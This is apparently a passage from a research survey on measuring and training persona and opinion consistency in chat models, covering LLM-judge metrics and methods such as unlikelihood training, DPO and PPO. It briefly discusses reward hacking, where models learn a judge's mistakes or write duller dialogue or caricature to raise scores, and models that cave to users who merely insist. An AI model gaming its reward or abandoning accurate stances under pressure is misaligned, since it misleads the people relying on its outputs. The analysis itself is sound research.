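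For "Q&A" consistency, the judge writes *K* multiple-choice questions about the persona (five in the experiments). The model answers them in character at each point in the conversation:

$$C_{Q\&A} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Here *a_k* is the answer that the persona implies for question *k*, and *â*_{t,k} is the model's answer after reply *t*.

The three scores can conflict even for a very short conversation. Suppose a persona has two sentences, "I am a nurse" and "I surf every weekend", and two diagnostic questions, one about the speaker's job and one about how often the speaker surfs. Assume the model answers each question from its latest remark on the subject, or from the persona if it has made none.

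| What the reply claims | Fits the persona | Fits all earlier replies | Diagnostic answers that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The speaker is a nurse | 1 | – | 2 of 2 |
| 2. The speaker has never surfed | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 3. The speaker spends weekends on dry land | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 4. The speaker surfed on Saturday, as usual | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| **Score** | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

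Reply 4 returns to the persona but is the only reply that loses a point on line-to-line consistency. If the speaker had kept denying ever having surfed, the line-to-line score would have risen to 1 and the persona score dropped to 0.25. The Q&A score is the highest of the three only because half the questions are about the job, which the speaker never got wrong.

Real conversations show a similar split. Abdulhai and colleagues had three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B) each play a student, a therapy patient and a chat partner. The line-to-line score was 0.90 or higher in seven of the nine combinations, but the persona score was below 0.75 in five. As a chat partner, Llama scored 0.99 against its own replies and 0.62 against its persona. Larger models did very well as students and chat partners but still struggled as patients. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 0.89 line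 to line and 0.46 against the persona in the patient role.

In longer conversations, Llama's and Mistral's persona scores gradually fell while their line-to-line scores rose. The rise is surprising because each new reply has more earlier replies to conflict with. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that replies that depart from the persona tend to agree with one another, as replies 2 and 3 do in the table. The judge may also miss more conflicts in a long transcript, which would raise the line-to-line score.

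The Q&A scores vary less, from 0.75 to 0.89. The prompt repeats the persona with every question, so the model can take the right answer from it even if its earlier replies in the conversation contradicted the persona. The score is therefore a weak test of whether a model's beliefs have stayed the same.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

Abdulhai and colleagues asked thirty people to rate lines of dialogue from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. According to their tables, the average Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 between the judge and people, and 0.30 among the people themselves. The paper's text gives these averages as 0.40 and 0.06. In both versions, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

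At least one entry in the tables also has a problem. For Q&A consistency in open-ended chat, the judge and people agreed on 49.60 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.504. Kappa can't exceed the raw agreement on the same items, so either the two figures come from different comparisons or one of them is wrong.

The low agreement among people matters more than the exact averages. If people often disagree about whether a line breaks character, a judge can score higher than the typical person just by matching the majority. That makes it a convenient substitute for a panel of raters, but the panel's verdict may be unreliable.

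The example transcripts in the paper's appendix include some clear mistakes by the judge. For the persona score, the judge gives a one-sentence reason and then answers YES if the line contradicts the persona. One student persona likes to connect ideas from different subjects, and in five replies the student links Homer to Greek tragedy and philosophy. The judge describes all five replies as fitting this learning style but still answers YES for three of them, so the conversation scored 0.4 instead of 1.0. In another transcript, the persona is a patient with impostor syndrome, and the judge rejected a line about living "on borrowed time" on the grounds that fear of failure conflicts with self-doubt.

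Judging lines in isolation causes a different kind of error. Ethan, a persona from Wisconsin, works on sustainability at a brewery. In two replies, the model playing him claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue, and the judge flagged both. When the model then talked about Ethan's five years with the same rescue organisation, the judge accepted the line because, on its own, it suits someone who cares about the environment. These few printed examples can't show how common such errors are.

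A judge can also share the errors of the models it scores. Here the judge was Llama 3.1 70B, and one of the models it scored was a smaller Llama. The smaller Llama had the lowest persona score of the three models as a chat partner, so the judge evidently did not just favour its own model family. But if both models make the same error about a condition like impostor syndrome, the judge will accept it.

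Newer judges have done better in some tests. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to score role-playing models on 200 queries. Its scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which tested long persona conversations, agreement between the judge and one of the researchers varied widely with the task. Kappa was 0.96 at best, 0.44 for how well a model followed instructions specific to its role, and 0.12 where several responses were often equally acceptable. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that people, too, agreed only weakly on subjective criteria such as whether a model keeps the same style across turns. Judges seem most reliable when they can check the reply against a definite fact or rule.

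A judge's accuracy can also change once a fault becomes rare. Luo and Laban, who reduced persona drift by relabelling transcripts, used Qwen-max as the judge to detect echoing, in which one speaker takes on the other's role. In a sample of ordinary transcripts, where echoing was common, 97 per cent of the conversations it flagged were real cases. Human annotators found no echoing in the relabelled conversations, but Qwen-max still flagged between 3 and 24 per cent of them, depending on the pair of models.

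### Asking the model about itself

Luo and Laban measure drift without judging the replies at all. Their three questions, which the model answers before and during the conversation, are about the principles behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of its life. Each time, a separate call to the same model receives the persona, the conversation so far and the questions, so the answers never become part of the conversation. Drift is the distance between the embeddings of the old and new answers:

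$$\text{drift}_t = 1 - \cos\bigl(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\bigr)$$

*A*₀ is the answer before the conversation, *A_t* the answer at turn *t*, and *E* the embedding. Drift is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

This method can detect gradual changes that no single reply reveals, and it needs no judge. But the numbers are hard to interpret. Relabelling lowered drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question, and the scale doesn't show how large a change must be for a user to notice it. Embeddings also mix style with content, so distance is only a rough sign of contradiction.

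Drift is measured from the model's own first answer, not from the persona, so a model that gets its persona wrong at the start and never changes its answers has no drift. Conversely, a changed answer can count as drift even when it fits the persona. The question about decisions covers what guides the speaker "in this situation", and a worried client who has just received useful advice might reasonably answer it differently.

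Luo and Laban also checked whether a persona stays recognisable from one conversation to the next. They generated ten conversations for each persona, embedded everything the persona's speaker said in each one, and found the other conversation with the closest embedding. It belonged to the same persona in 50 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models, compared with 2 per cent by chance. However, each persona comes with an occupation and a problem to discuss, such as a legal or financial worry. Two conversations about the same problem would have similar embeddings even if the speaker's personality had changed.

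### Opinions across wordings and topics

A judge can check a model's answers against an assigned persona, but has no such reference for the model's own opinions. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) instead compare a model's answers with each other. Paraphrase consistency is the similarity of its answers to different wordings of the same question, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. Topic consistency is the similarity of its answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia should also be legal. They expect less agreement between related questions, since a person can object to something morally without wanting to ban it.

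For each question, they record the probabilities that the model gives to supporting and opposing answers, and then measure how spread out these distributions are:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{JS}(C^*\,\|\,P_i)$$

*P_i* is the distribution of answers to question *i*, and *C*\* is the central distribution, the one with the lowest average distance to all the others. *D_JS* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A model that gives the same distribution every time scores 0. With two options, the score can reach about 0.46, for a model that switches from certain support to certain opposition. (The printed formula actually gives a smaller maximum, and 0.46 is its square root when calculated with natural logarithms.)

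Moore and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. The large models were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so. Consistency varied more between topics for chat models than for base models, which have had no fine-tuning. The chat version of Llama 3 70B had an inconsistency score of about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and about 0 on women's rights, while the base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1. Averaged over American topics, inconsistency was 0.29 for people, 0.19 for the chat version and 0.12 for the base version. Most chat models, though not Llama 3, were also less consistent than their base versions across paraphrases.

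Base models may score well partly because they spread their probability across the options. A model that is 60 per cent in favour under one wording and 60 per cent against under another has changed its preferred answer, but it scores only about 0.07 on a scale where a complete reversal scores 0.46. Fine-tuning can make answers much more extreme. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option. When such a model changes its answer, it gets nearly the maximum penalty. The human participants picked one answer per question, so their changes also counted in full.

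Santurkar and colleagues had earlier measured consistency in a different way. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American opinion polls, and compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their score is the share of topics on which a model is closest to the same group as it is overall:

$$C_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[G_j = G_{best}\bigr]$$

*N* is the number of topics, *G_j* is the group whose answers are closest to the model's on topic *j*, and *G_best* is the closest group when all topics count equally. The score is calculated separately for traits such as income, religion and ideology, then averaged. The nine models scored between 0.39 and 0.62. Even text-davinci-003, which generally gave liberal answers, was closer to conservatives on religion.

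A model can score low on this test without contradicting itself. It never has to answer the same question twice, and many people hold liberal views on some topics and conservative views on others. A slight shift on one topic could also change which group counts as closest, because the similarity scores can be nearly equal. For text-davinci-002, they ranged only from 0.758 to 0.764 across the five income groups.

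Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested whether a stance survives being turned into text, which is closer to how people use chat models for writing. They gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and asked it for a short argument. A second call to the same model saw only the proposition and the argument and had to identify the stance. The stance preservation rate is the average probability that it recovers the original one:

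$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_{ii}$$

Here *p_ii* is the probability that an argument written from stance *i* is identified as stance *i*. The final score is the average result over 112 propositions. Random guessing would score 0.2. None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the default prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.59.

For GPT-5.4, most of the loss was in strength of opinion. It recovered the two strong stances at least 98 per cent of the time but "Agree" only 15 per cent and "Disagree" 14 per cent, usually because the moderate stance came back as the strong one. Reversals from one side to the other made up 1.8 per cent of all outcomes. Its score rises from 0.59 to 0.92 when stances are counted only as for, against or neutral. The lower score still matters to someone whose mild reservations are turned into strong opposition.

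A failure on the test could also come from either the writing or the reading. To find out which, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether the use of AI should be abandoned. For each of the 20 arguments meant to agree, most readers said it disagreed, so the model had written the wrong thing. People read the arguments meant to disagree mildly as mild disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently read them as strong disagreement. Individual readers matched the majority 74 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47 per cent. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority, and it covers only one proposition.

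### Vague replies and changes of mind

A model can avoid contradictions by saying almost nothing. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) built a bot that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context, and were told to fail any that was illogical or factually wrong. The bot passed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a chat model of the period. The bot should also score close to a perfect 1 on Abdulhai and colleagues' line-to-line measure.

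Adiwardana and colleagues therefore added a second question, whether the reply was specific to the conversation. None of the bot's replies were specific, compared with 39 per cent of DialoGPT's. DialoGPT averaged 51 per cent across the two measures, ahead of the bot's 35 per cent. Google later used both questions to evaluate LaMDA. In the LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues count self-contradiction as a failure to make sense. They score role consistency separately, by asking whether a reply sounds like something an agent in that role would say.

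Abdulhai and colleagues' persona score has no such safeguard. One transcript with a perfect score features Anaís, a social work student in Chicago who loves cooking. In all five of her replies, she talks about food bringing people together, in much the same words, and reveals almost nothing else about herself. The researchers also noticed that Llama 3.1 8B wrote more varied dialogue than Mistral but had lower persona scores. They later used this score as a training reward, which a model could increase by writing duller dialogue.

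The persona score can also penalise a change that makes sense. Henry, another simulated patient, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He brushes the therapist off for four replies. After further gentle questioning, he admits he fears people will find out he is "not as put together" as he pretends to be. The judge marked this reply as inconsistent, even though therapy is meant to help guarded patients open up.

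Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. They had good reason to be strict, because simulated patients often recover completely after a few turns. But a judge given only one line can't distinguish a sudden recovery from a gradual change. It would need the conversation to assess whether anything in it explains the new attitude. Paraphrase tests largely avoid this problem for opinions, since rewording a question gives a model no reason to change its answer.

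## Which training methods make replies more consistent?

Fine-tuning can make a chat model fit its persona much better. The largest gains have come from methods that penalise or score bad replies, because imitating good ones leaves many contradictions in place. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of a simulated patient's replies that fit the persona from 66 to 90 per cent, while imitation lowered it to 56 per cent. But researchers often measure the improvement with the classifier or LLM judge that supplied the training signal, or a closely related one, so the reported gains may be too large.

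### Imitating good conversations

Models that learn only from example replies are never penalized for producing contradictions, according to Shea and Yu's *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, tested how likely a dialogue model was to produce contradictions. They fine-tuned the model on ConvAI2, an extended version of Persona-Chat, then gave it pairs of lines from Dialogue NLI, with the first line as context and the second as a possible reply. They recorded the perplexity of each reply, which is *e* raised to the power of the average cross-entropy loss per token, so a lower value means the reply is more likely under the model. Perplexity averaged 12.5 for contradictory replies and 36.7 for neutral ones. When a contradictory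 reply was compared with a neutral one, the contradictory reply had the lower perplexity 82 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues think shared wording is part of the reason the model contradicts itself. "I love running" shares more words with "I do not like running" than a remark about cooking does, and the model had learned that replies tend to stay on the subject.

The examples also contain few cases in which the persona matters. Lee, Choi and Lee (2025), in *MoCoRP*, ran an NLI classifier over ConvAI2 and found that 84 per cent of the pairs of persona sentences and replies were neutral. Much of this is unavoidable, since a reply about a dog is bound to be neutral towards the speaker's job, but it leaves the model few examples of persona use to learn from. *CRPO* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for role-playing, adds that supervised training often teaches a character's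 surface style. A model can pick up a sailor's vocabulary without learning what the sailor knows or wants.

### Making contradictions less likely

Li and colleagues' remedy, unlikelihood training, uses labelled contradictions as examples of what to avoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\sum_{t}\log\bigl(1-p(y^-_t\mid x,\,y^-_{<t})\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{UL}$$

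*y*⁻ is a reply that contradicts the context *x*, and *y*⁻_t is its token at position *t*. The first loss is small when the model gives these tokens a low probability. The second formula adds this loss, weighted by α, to the ordinary loss on acceptable replies.

Suppose the context is "I do not like running" and the labelled contradiction is "I love running". If the model gives "I", "love" and "running" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, they add 0.69, 0.51 and 2.30 to the loss, or about 3.5 in total. Lowering the probability of "love" to 0.05 cuts its penalty from 0.51 to 0.05, but "running" gets the largest penalty even though it is harmless in itself. Because the loss penalises every word of a contradiction, the model also needs acceptable examples such as "I despise running" to learn that "love" was the problem.

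Li and colleagues trained on Dialogue NLI's contradictions and tested the model on pairs of lines and on whole conversations.

| Measure | Two lines, before | Two lines, after | Conversation, before | Conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Neutral reply more likely than contradiction | 18% | 78% | 36.8% | 69.8% |

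The model's perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 replies rose only slightly, from 11.4 to at most 11.9. The improvement was smaller in whole conversations, which are closer to real use, and the trained model still gave the contradiction a higher probability than the neutral reply 30 per cent of the time.

Nie and colleagues, who built the DECODE contradiction dataset, objected that this study was preliminary and had not measured contradictions in text the model generated. A model can rank two given sentences correctly and still write a third that contradicts its persona.

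*N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2022) later tested generated replies, but only to yes-or-no questions. In a typical case, the model has already said it is in North Carolina, and the user asks, "Aren't you in South Carolina?" The researchers fine-tuned Blender, a chatbot with three billion parameters, with and without the unlikelihood loss. Each version generated its ten most likely replies to each question, and a classifier sorted the replies into yes and no.

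Their figures imply that, after ordinary fine-tuning, 41 per cent of replies were consistent when the right answer was yes and 76 per cent when it was no. With the strongest unlikelihood setting, these shares rose to 88 and 91 per cent. The method therefore reduces contradictions in generated text, at least in short factual answers. However, it also produced ten contradictory replies out of ten for 9 per cent of the yes questions and 6 per cent of the no questions, which almost never happened after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who filters out contradictory replies would have none left for these questions.

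BoB ("BERT over BERT"), a 2021 model, was designed to work around the scarcity of labelled contradictions in persona dialogue. One encoder reads the persona and conversation, and two decoders produce the reply. The first decoder learns from dialogue, and the second revises the first one's output to fit the persona. Lee and colleagues note that BoB learns about consistency through unlikelihood training on NLI data from outside dialogue. Because the second decoder is separate, it can learn from sentence pairs that are not conversations.

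### Rewards from a classifier

Reinforcement learning can penalise contradictions that the model writes itself, whereas unlikelihood training works on contradictions that someone has already collected. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used an NLI classifier to compare a model's replies with its persona and made the classifier's output part of the reward. Another part came from a second classifier trained to distinguish human replies from generated ones, since a model rewarded only for consistency could just recite its persona. They evaluated the result with a different NLI model from the one used in the reward, a precaution that some later experiments lack.

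Generating and scoring new replies throughout training takes a lot of computation, so Shea and Yu proposed offline reinforcement learning, which applies rewards and penalties to a fixed set of existing replies. Because the model being trained did not write these replies and might never do so, the algorithm weights each one by how likely the current model is to write it. These weights can vary enormously and make training unstable, so Shea and Yu introduced a simpler weighting that reduces the variation. They report that both automatic and human evaluations found a social chatbot more consistent with its persona and better at conversation after training.

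### Scored examples and preference pairs

*Score Before You Speak* (Saggar, Darling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a model to learn from bad replies with the ordinary supervised loss. A program hides one noun at a time in each training reply, and a language model fills the gap with a different word. A second program scores the edited reply by its similarity to the original, which gets a score of 1.0. During training, the prompt includes the score, so the model learns what replies of each quality look like. After training, the prompt always asks for a score of 1.0.

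This increased the number of training replies in Persona-Chat from 65,719 to 189,294 without new human labels. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's persona consistency, as measured by an NLI classifier.

| Test data | Original replies only | Edited replies added, no scores | Edited replies added, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat | 57.9 | 43.2 | 64.5 |
| ConvAI2 | 64.1 | 51.1 | 73.1 |

The same edited replies helped only when the model had a way to recognise them, and otherwise did harm. The method also raised the scores of DialoGPT, a much smaller model, by about 10 points on each dataset. The gains over the best rival methods were smaller. On ConvAI2, for example, a rival using a Llama 2 model scored 69.8.

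The model seems to have learned a simpler distinction than the researchers intended. It may mostly be telling original replies from edited ones, which would still be useful. When they asked DialoGPT for a similarity score of 0.95 instead of 1.0 on Persona-Chat, consistency fell from 66.6 to 54.2, but asking for 0.75 lowered it only to 51.1. The similarity score is also a rough guide to consistency, because changing "my dog" to "my cat" leaves a sentence very similar but may contradict the persona.

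Four people compared 100 replies and gave the new method an average rating of 2.86 for persona consistency, versus 2.58 for ordinary fine-tuning. A rating of 1 means that a reply contradicts the persona, 3 means that it reflects the persona, and 2 means that it does neither. The new method could therefore have scored higher because the model mentioned its persona more often, even if it contradicted the persona just as often.

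Lee and colleagues' method, MoCoRP, makes the relation between persona and reply explicit. In its version for large models, one model drafts a reply, and an NLI classifier labels each persona sentence as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards the draft. A second model receives these labels in its prompt and writes the final reply. Both models are trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with the real reply as the preferred response and a randomly chosen reply as the rejected one. The next table gives their consistency scores on ConvAI2. A reply gains a point for each persona sentence it entails and loses one for each it contradicts, so these scores can't be compared with those of Saggar and colleagues.

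| Model | Supervised | Supervised, with labels | DPO added | DPO added, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 18.83 | 18.95 | 21.20 | 20.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.36 | 17.47 | 18.57 | 18.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.46 | 16.57 | 17.35 | 17.78 |

The labels, the new part of the method, changed the scores very little and lowered one of them. DPO made a bigger difference, even though its rejected replies were random lines and seldom direct contradictions. It probably taught the models to use the persona and the conversation more. The smallest model also has the highest score, perhaps because it repeats its persona more often. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of human raters to judge quality, and tested only a smaller version of MoCoRP, based on the language model BART. GPT-4o rated that version's use of the persona at 0.49, compared with 0.46 for replies written by people.

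### Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

The methods so far mostly train on one reply at a time, following a conversation someone else wrote. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations it generated itself, playing a chat partner, a student and a therapy patient.

They started with about 39,000 lines of dialogue, in which Llama, Gemma and Mistral models had played these roles. They compared three ways of training on them:

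1. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to predict the next line from the role, the persona and the conversation so far.
2. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an offline method, continued from the supervised model. It learns from single replies marked as desirable or undesirable, and here the marks came from the LLM judge's consistency scores.
3. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an online method, also continued from the supervised model. The model held new conversations, and the judge rewarded each of its replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, for fitting the persona.

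Afterwards, each model held 40 new conversations of 10 to 60 lines, using ten of the existing personas. The table gives the average share of replies that the judge found consistent with the persona.

| Role | Untrained | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

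Compared with the untrained model, PPO cut the share of inconsistent replies from 38 to 2 per cent for the chat partner, from 18 to 1 per cent for the student, and from 34 to 10 per cent for the patient. This raised their consistency scores by 58.5, 20.6 and 37.6 per cent, respectively.

As a chat partner, the supervised model did as well as the PPO model. It was trained on lines from three models, two of which, Gemma and Mistral, were already much more consistent in this role than Llama, so it had good examples to learn from. As a patient, it scored below all three.

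The supervised training used all the conversations, good and bad. A stronger comparison would have used only the lines the judge approved of, since the scores were already available. Without it, it is unclear how much of PPO's advantage comes from training on the model's own conversations and how much from using the judge's scores. KTO also used the scores, but it did worse than even the untrained model in two roles, possibly because its examples were fixed and came partly from other models, so it got no feedback on the trained model's own replies.

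Conversation length affected scores most in the patient role. As conversations grew from 10 to 60 lines, the untrained model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.57, KTO's from 0.58 to 0.17, and PPO's from 0.95 to 0.88. PPO slowed the drift but did not stop it. These figures come from about ten conversations at each length.

### Testing the result

The same score, from the judge Llama 3.1 70B, was used as both the reward and the main test. If the judge wrongly approves certain kinds of reply, PPO will teach the model to write them, and they will raise its test score. The judge sees each line on its own, so the reward also didn't directly discourage the model from contradicting itself on matters outside the persona. Abdulhai and colleagues had three measures of consistency but reported only this one for the trained models.

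People rated 30 lines from the trained models, ten for each role. The researchers write that these ratings support the improvement, but the results section gives no separate score for them. Ten lines per role could confirm that the models had not started writing nonsense, but are too few to check the size of the gains.

In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), a judge gave one reply the top persona score of 5 because it was full of the character's verbal habits, even though it brought in unrelated content. The system with the highest average persona score, 4.92, got only 0.19 on a measure that also takes meaning into account. The researchers' own DPO-trained system got 3.14 for persona and 0.63 on the second measure. Using the persona score alone as a training reward would favour caricature.

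An alternative is to compare a model's replies with a real person's. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for replies that a judge, given a user's earlier messages, cannot tell from the user's own. Both LLM judges and people found the resulting models more human-like than models trained to match the real reply's wording or content. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, though the human evaluation makes that less of a worry here. The method also needs records of real users, which don't exist for an invented character.

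### Training against drift

More recent methods try to keep a model consistent over a whole interaction. *CustomerSim* (2026) tests models that play shoppers with fixed requirements, and finds that even leading models are too lenient and accept products their persona should reject outright. The paper applies reinforcement learning to the whole shopping session and rewards decisions that respect the persona. A refusal to buy is easier to check than whether a remark sounds in character. The paper also tests prompts as a fix. Instructions about style made the shoppers sound more human but severely weakened their adherence to the persona.

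*CRPO* adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several replies to one prompt and learns from how each compares with the group's average. The researchers argue that standard GRPO, built for problems with a correct answer, gives unclear rewards for role-playing and makes different characters sound alike. Standard GRPO also applies the same limits to every character, although some are harder to learn than others. The researchers redesigned the method around the character and report better consistency, fewer fabrications and greater robustness.

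Models drift more on some subjects than on others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues' study of the assistant persona that models learn in training, found that models drifted from this persona in emotional and self-reflective conversations but stayed close to it when discussing coding and writing. Similarly, the patient remained the least consistent role after PPO in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment. Training on conversations about practical tasks may therefore give a model little practice in the situations where it is most likely to drift.

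Preventing all change would also be a mistake. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, study this problem for a different sort of persona, the model's record of the user's preferences. Their system, CORE, decides after each message whether to commit new evidence to the record, defer the decision or ignore the evidence. It then updates its belief in each possible preference *v*:

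$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\,\exp\bigl(g_t\,\Delta_t(v)\bigr)$$

Here *b* is the strength of the belief, Δ is how strongly the latest message supports *v*, and *g* is a gate between 0 and 1 that stays at 0 unless the system commits. Suppose the system is 80 per cent sure that a user prefers tea to coffee, and two passing remarks each favour coffee by one unit of Δ. If *g* is 1 both times, its confidence that the user prefers tea falls to 60 per cent and then to 35 per cent. If the system defers both times, its confidence stays at 80 per cent until clearer evidence arrives.

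Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with three billion parameters, first on examples of correct decisions and then with PPO. The reward was based 35 per cent on correct actions and 30 per cent on an accurate record, with the rest based on the quality of the reply and on asking for clarification when appropriate. Their method, CORE, achieved the best personalised alignment of the methods they compared on two benchmarks. The same approach may not work for a model's own persona, but something similar might preserve the justified changes that Abdulhai and colleagues' reward penalises.

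### Personas that clash with a model's defaults

Developers train most chat models to be helpful, agreeable and cautious, so some personas require a model to act against its earlier training. *RoleCDE* (2026) builds training data for characters whose values conflict with conventional ones. Each prompt describes a character, a situation, three conventional values and one conflicting personal value, then offers two courses of action. A language model writes up to four responses. Each response either follows one side fully or compromises but ends up choosing that side.

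For supervised training, the researchers keep only responses that choose the character's side. For DPO, they pair a full commitment to the character's values with a full commitment to conventional ones, and a compromise with a compromise. This matching helps the model learn which values to favor instead of, say, a preference for firm answers. The method is useful for writing convincing villains, but it also trains the model to put a prompt's values ahead of its safer defaults. A developer would need to confine this behavior to fiction.

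A persona can also clash with a stereotype. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) uses real survey respondents, who often hold unexpected combinations of opinions, like a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal. Its system, QuirkyMind, keeps the language model frozen and trains small added components. One step uses the same kind of contrastive loss as the best FaithDial model to move the internal representation of the persona closer to the respondent's real answer and away from the other options. Another step trains the system to put the answer into words.

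Across seven subjects, Llama 3.1 8B predicted an average of 28.8 per cent of the answers correctly from a prompt alone and 40.7 per cent with QuirkyMind. Accuracy rose most in politics, from 13.8 to 48.4 per cent, and fell slightly in religion.

Some of the improvement on politics could come from models switching to a more common answer, with little understanding of unusual individuals. All three models tested scored exactly 13.8 per cent from the prompt alone, as they would if each gave the same option every time. With one earlier exchange in the prompt, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is what two runs at 13.8 and 47.2 per cent would produce. Mistral also scored exactly 47.2 per cent with QuirkyMind.

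### Cost, labels and side effects

The training times that Abdulhai and colleagues report for one role allow a rough comparison of how much computing each method needs. Supervised training took about one GPU-hour (one hour on one graphics processor), KTO about 10, and PPO between 30 and 50, depending on the hardware. Generating and scoring the original conversations took longer than any of these, at roughly 100 to 140 GPU-hours. Once a developer has scored conversations, discarding the bad ones before supervised training takes almost no extra computing.

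| Method | What it needs besides good conversations | Main drawback in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | Labelled contradictions | For some questions, every candidate reply is wrong |
| Scored examples | A program to edit replies and score them | The score measures similarity, not consistency |
| DPO | A worse reply for each prompt | With random worse replies, may only increase mentions of the persona |
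| KTO | A verdict on each reply | Lower consistency than before training in two of three roles |
| PPO | A judge that scores new replies throughout training | The model can learn the judge's mistakes |

Training for consistency did not always make replies duller. Saggar and colleagues' method left the variety of Llama's wording about the same. GPT-4o rated the BART version of MoCoRP more engaging than ordinary fine-tuning, at 1.85 against 1.74 on a three-point scale. PPO's effect is less clear. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations for each role. In the patient role, the trained model scored only 35 per cent for informativeness and 40 per cent for adapting to the conversation, compared with 72 per cent on both in the chat partner role. The researchers report no such ratings for the untrained model, so the low scores may not be due to the training. PPO did not damage the model's general ability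 to follow instructions, as its win rate on a standard test was 22.5 per cent, against 22.9 per cent before training.

Chu and colleagues found a clearer trade-off between accuracy and variety on Persona-Chat. Ordinary fine-tuning with a small set of added parameters chose the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of its two-word sequences were distinct. QuirkyMind was right 97.6 per cent of the time, and 52 per cent of its sequences were distinct. Although its wording was more varied, its characters scored higher on a measure of exaggerated stereotypes, 0.86 against 0.73.

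Developers can also train against blandness directly. Li and colleagues applied their unlikelihood loss to words that the model used more often than people do. The most common words make up 40 per cent of human text but made up 49 per cent of the model's. The strongest setting brought this down to 40 per cent but raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4, which means the model became worse at predicting what people would say.

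## Can a model be trained to hold a chosen viewpoint under pressure?

Fine-tuning can give a chat model a chosen viewpoint, and it can make a character harder to dislodge than one set by a prompt. Most experiments on stance training don't test whether the viewpoint survives a user who keeps arguing. In tests from 2026, leading models still often gave way to users who merely insisted, though much less when their system prompt included an instruction to put accuracy first.

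A developer who trains a model to hold a stance may want it to express that stance when asked directly, express it however the question is worded, and keep it when the user disagrees. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. A model trained to support a carbon tax may say it supports one when asked, but also agree with the statement "There should not be a carbon tax" and drop its support as soon as the user objects. Opinion consistency scores, such as those of Moore and colleagues, would detect the contradiction but not the reversal after an objection.

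### Fine-tuning on opinions

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to take a side in American politics. They collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and left-leaning posts from Democratic sections of Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, turned the posts into training data in four steps:

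1. It scored each post from 0 (no political content) to 3 (a strong statement of the intended ideology), so that the researchers could discard the unsuitable ones.
2. It wrote an instruction that the post could answer.
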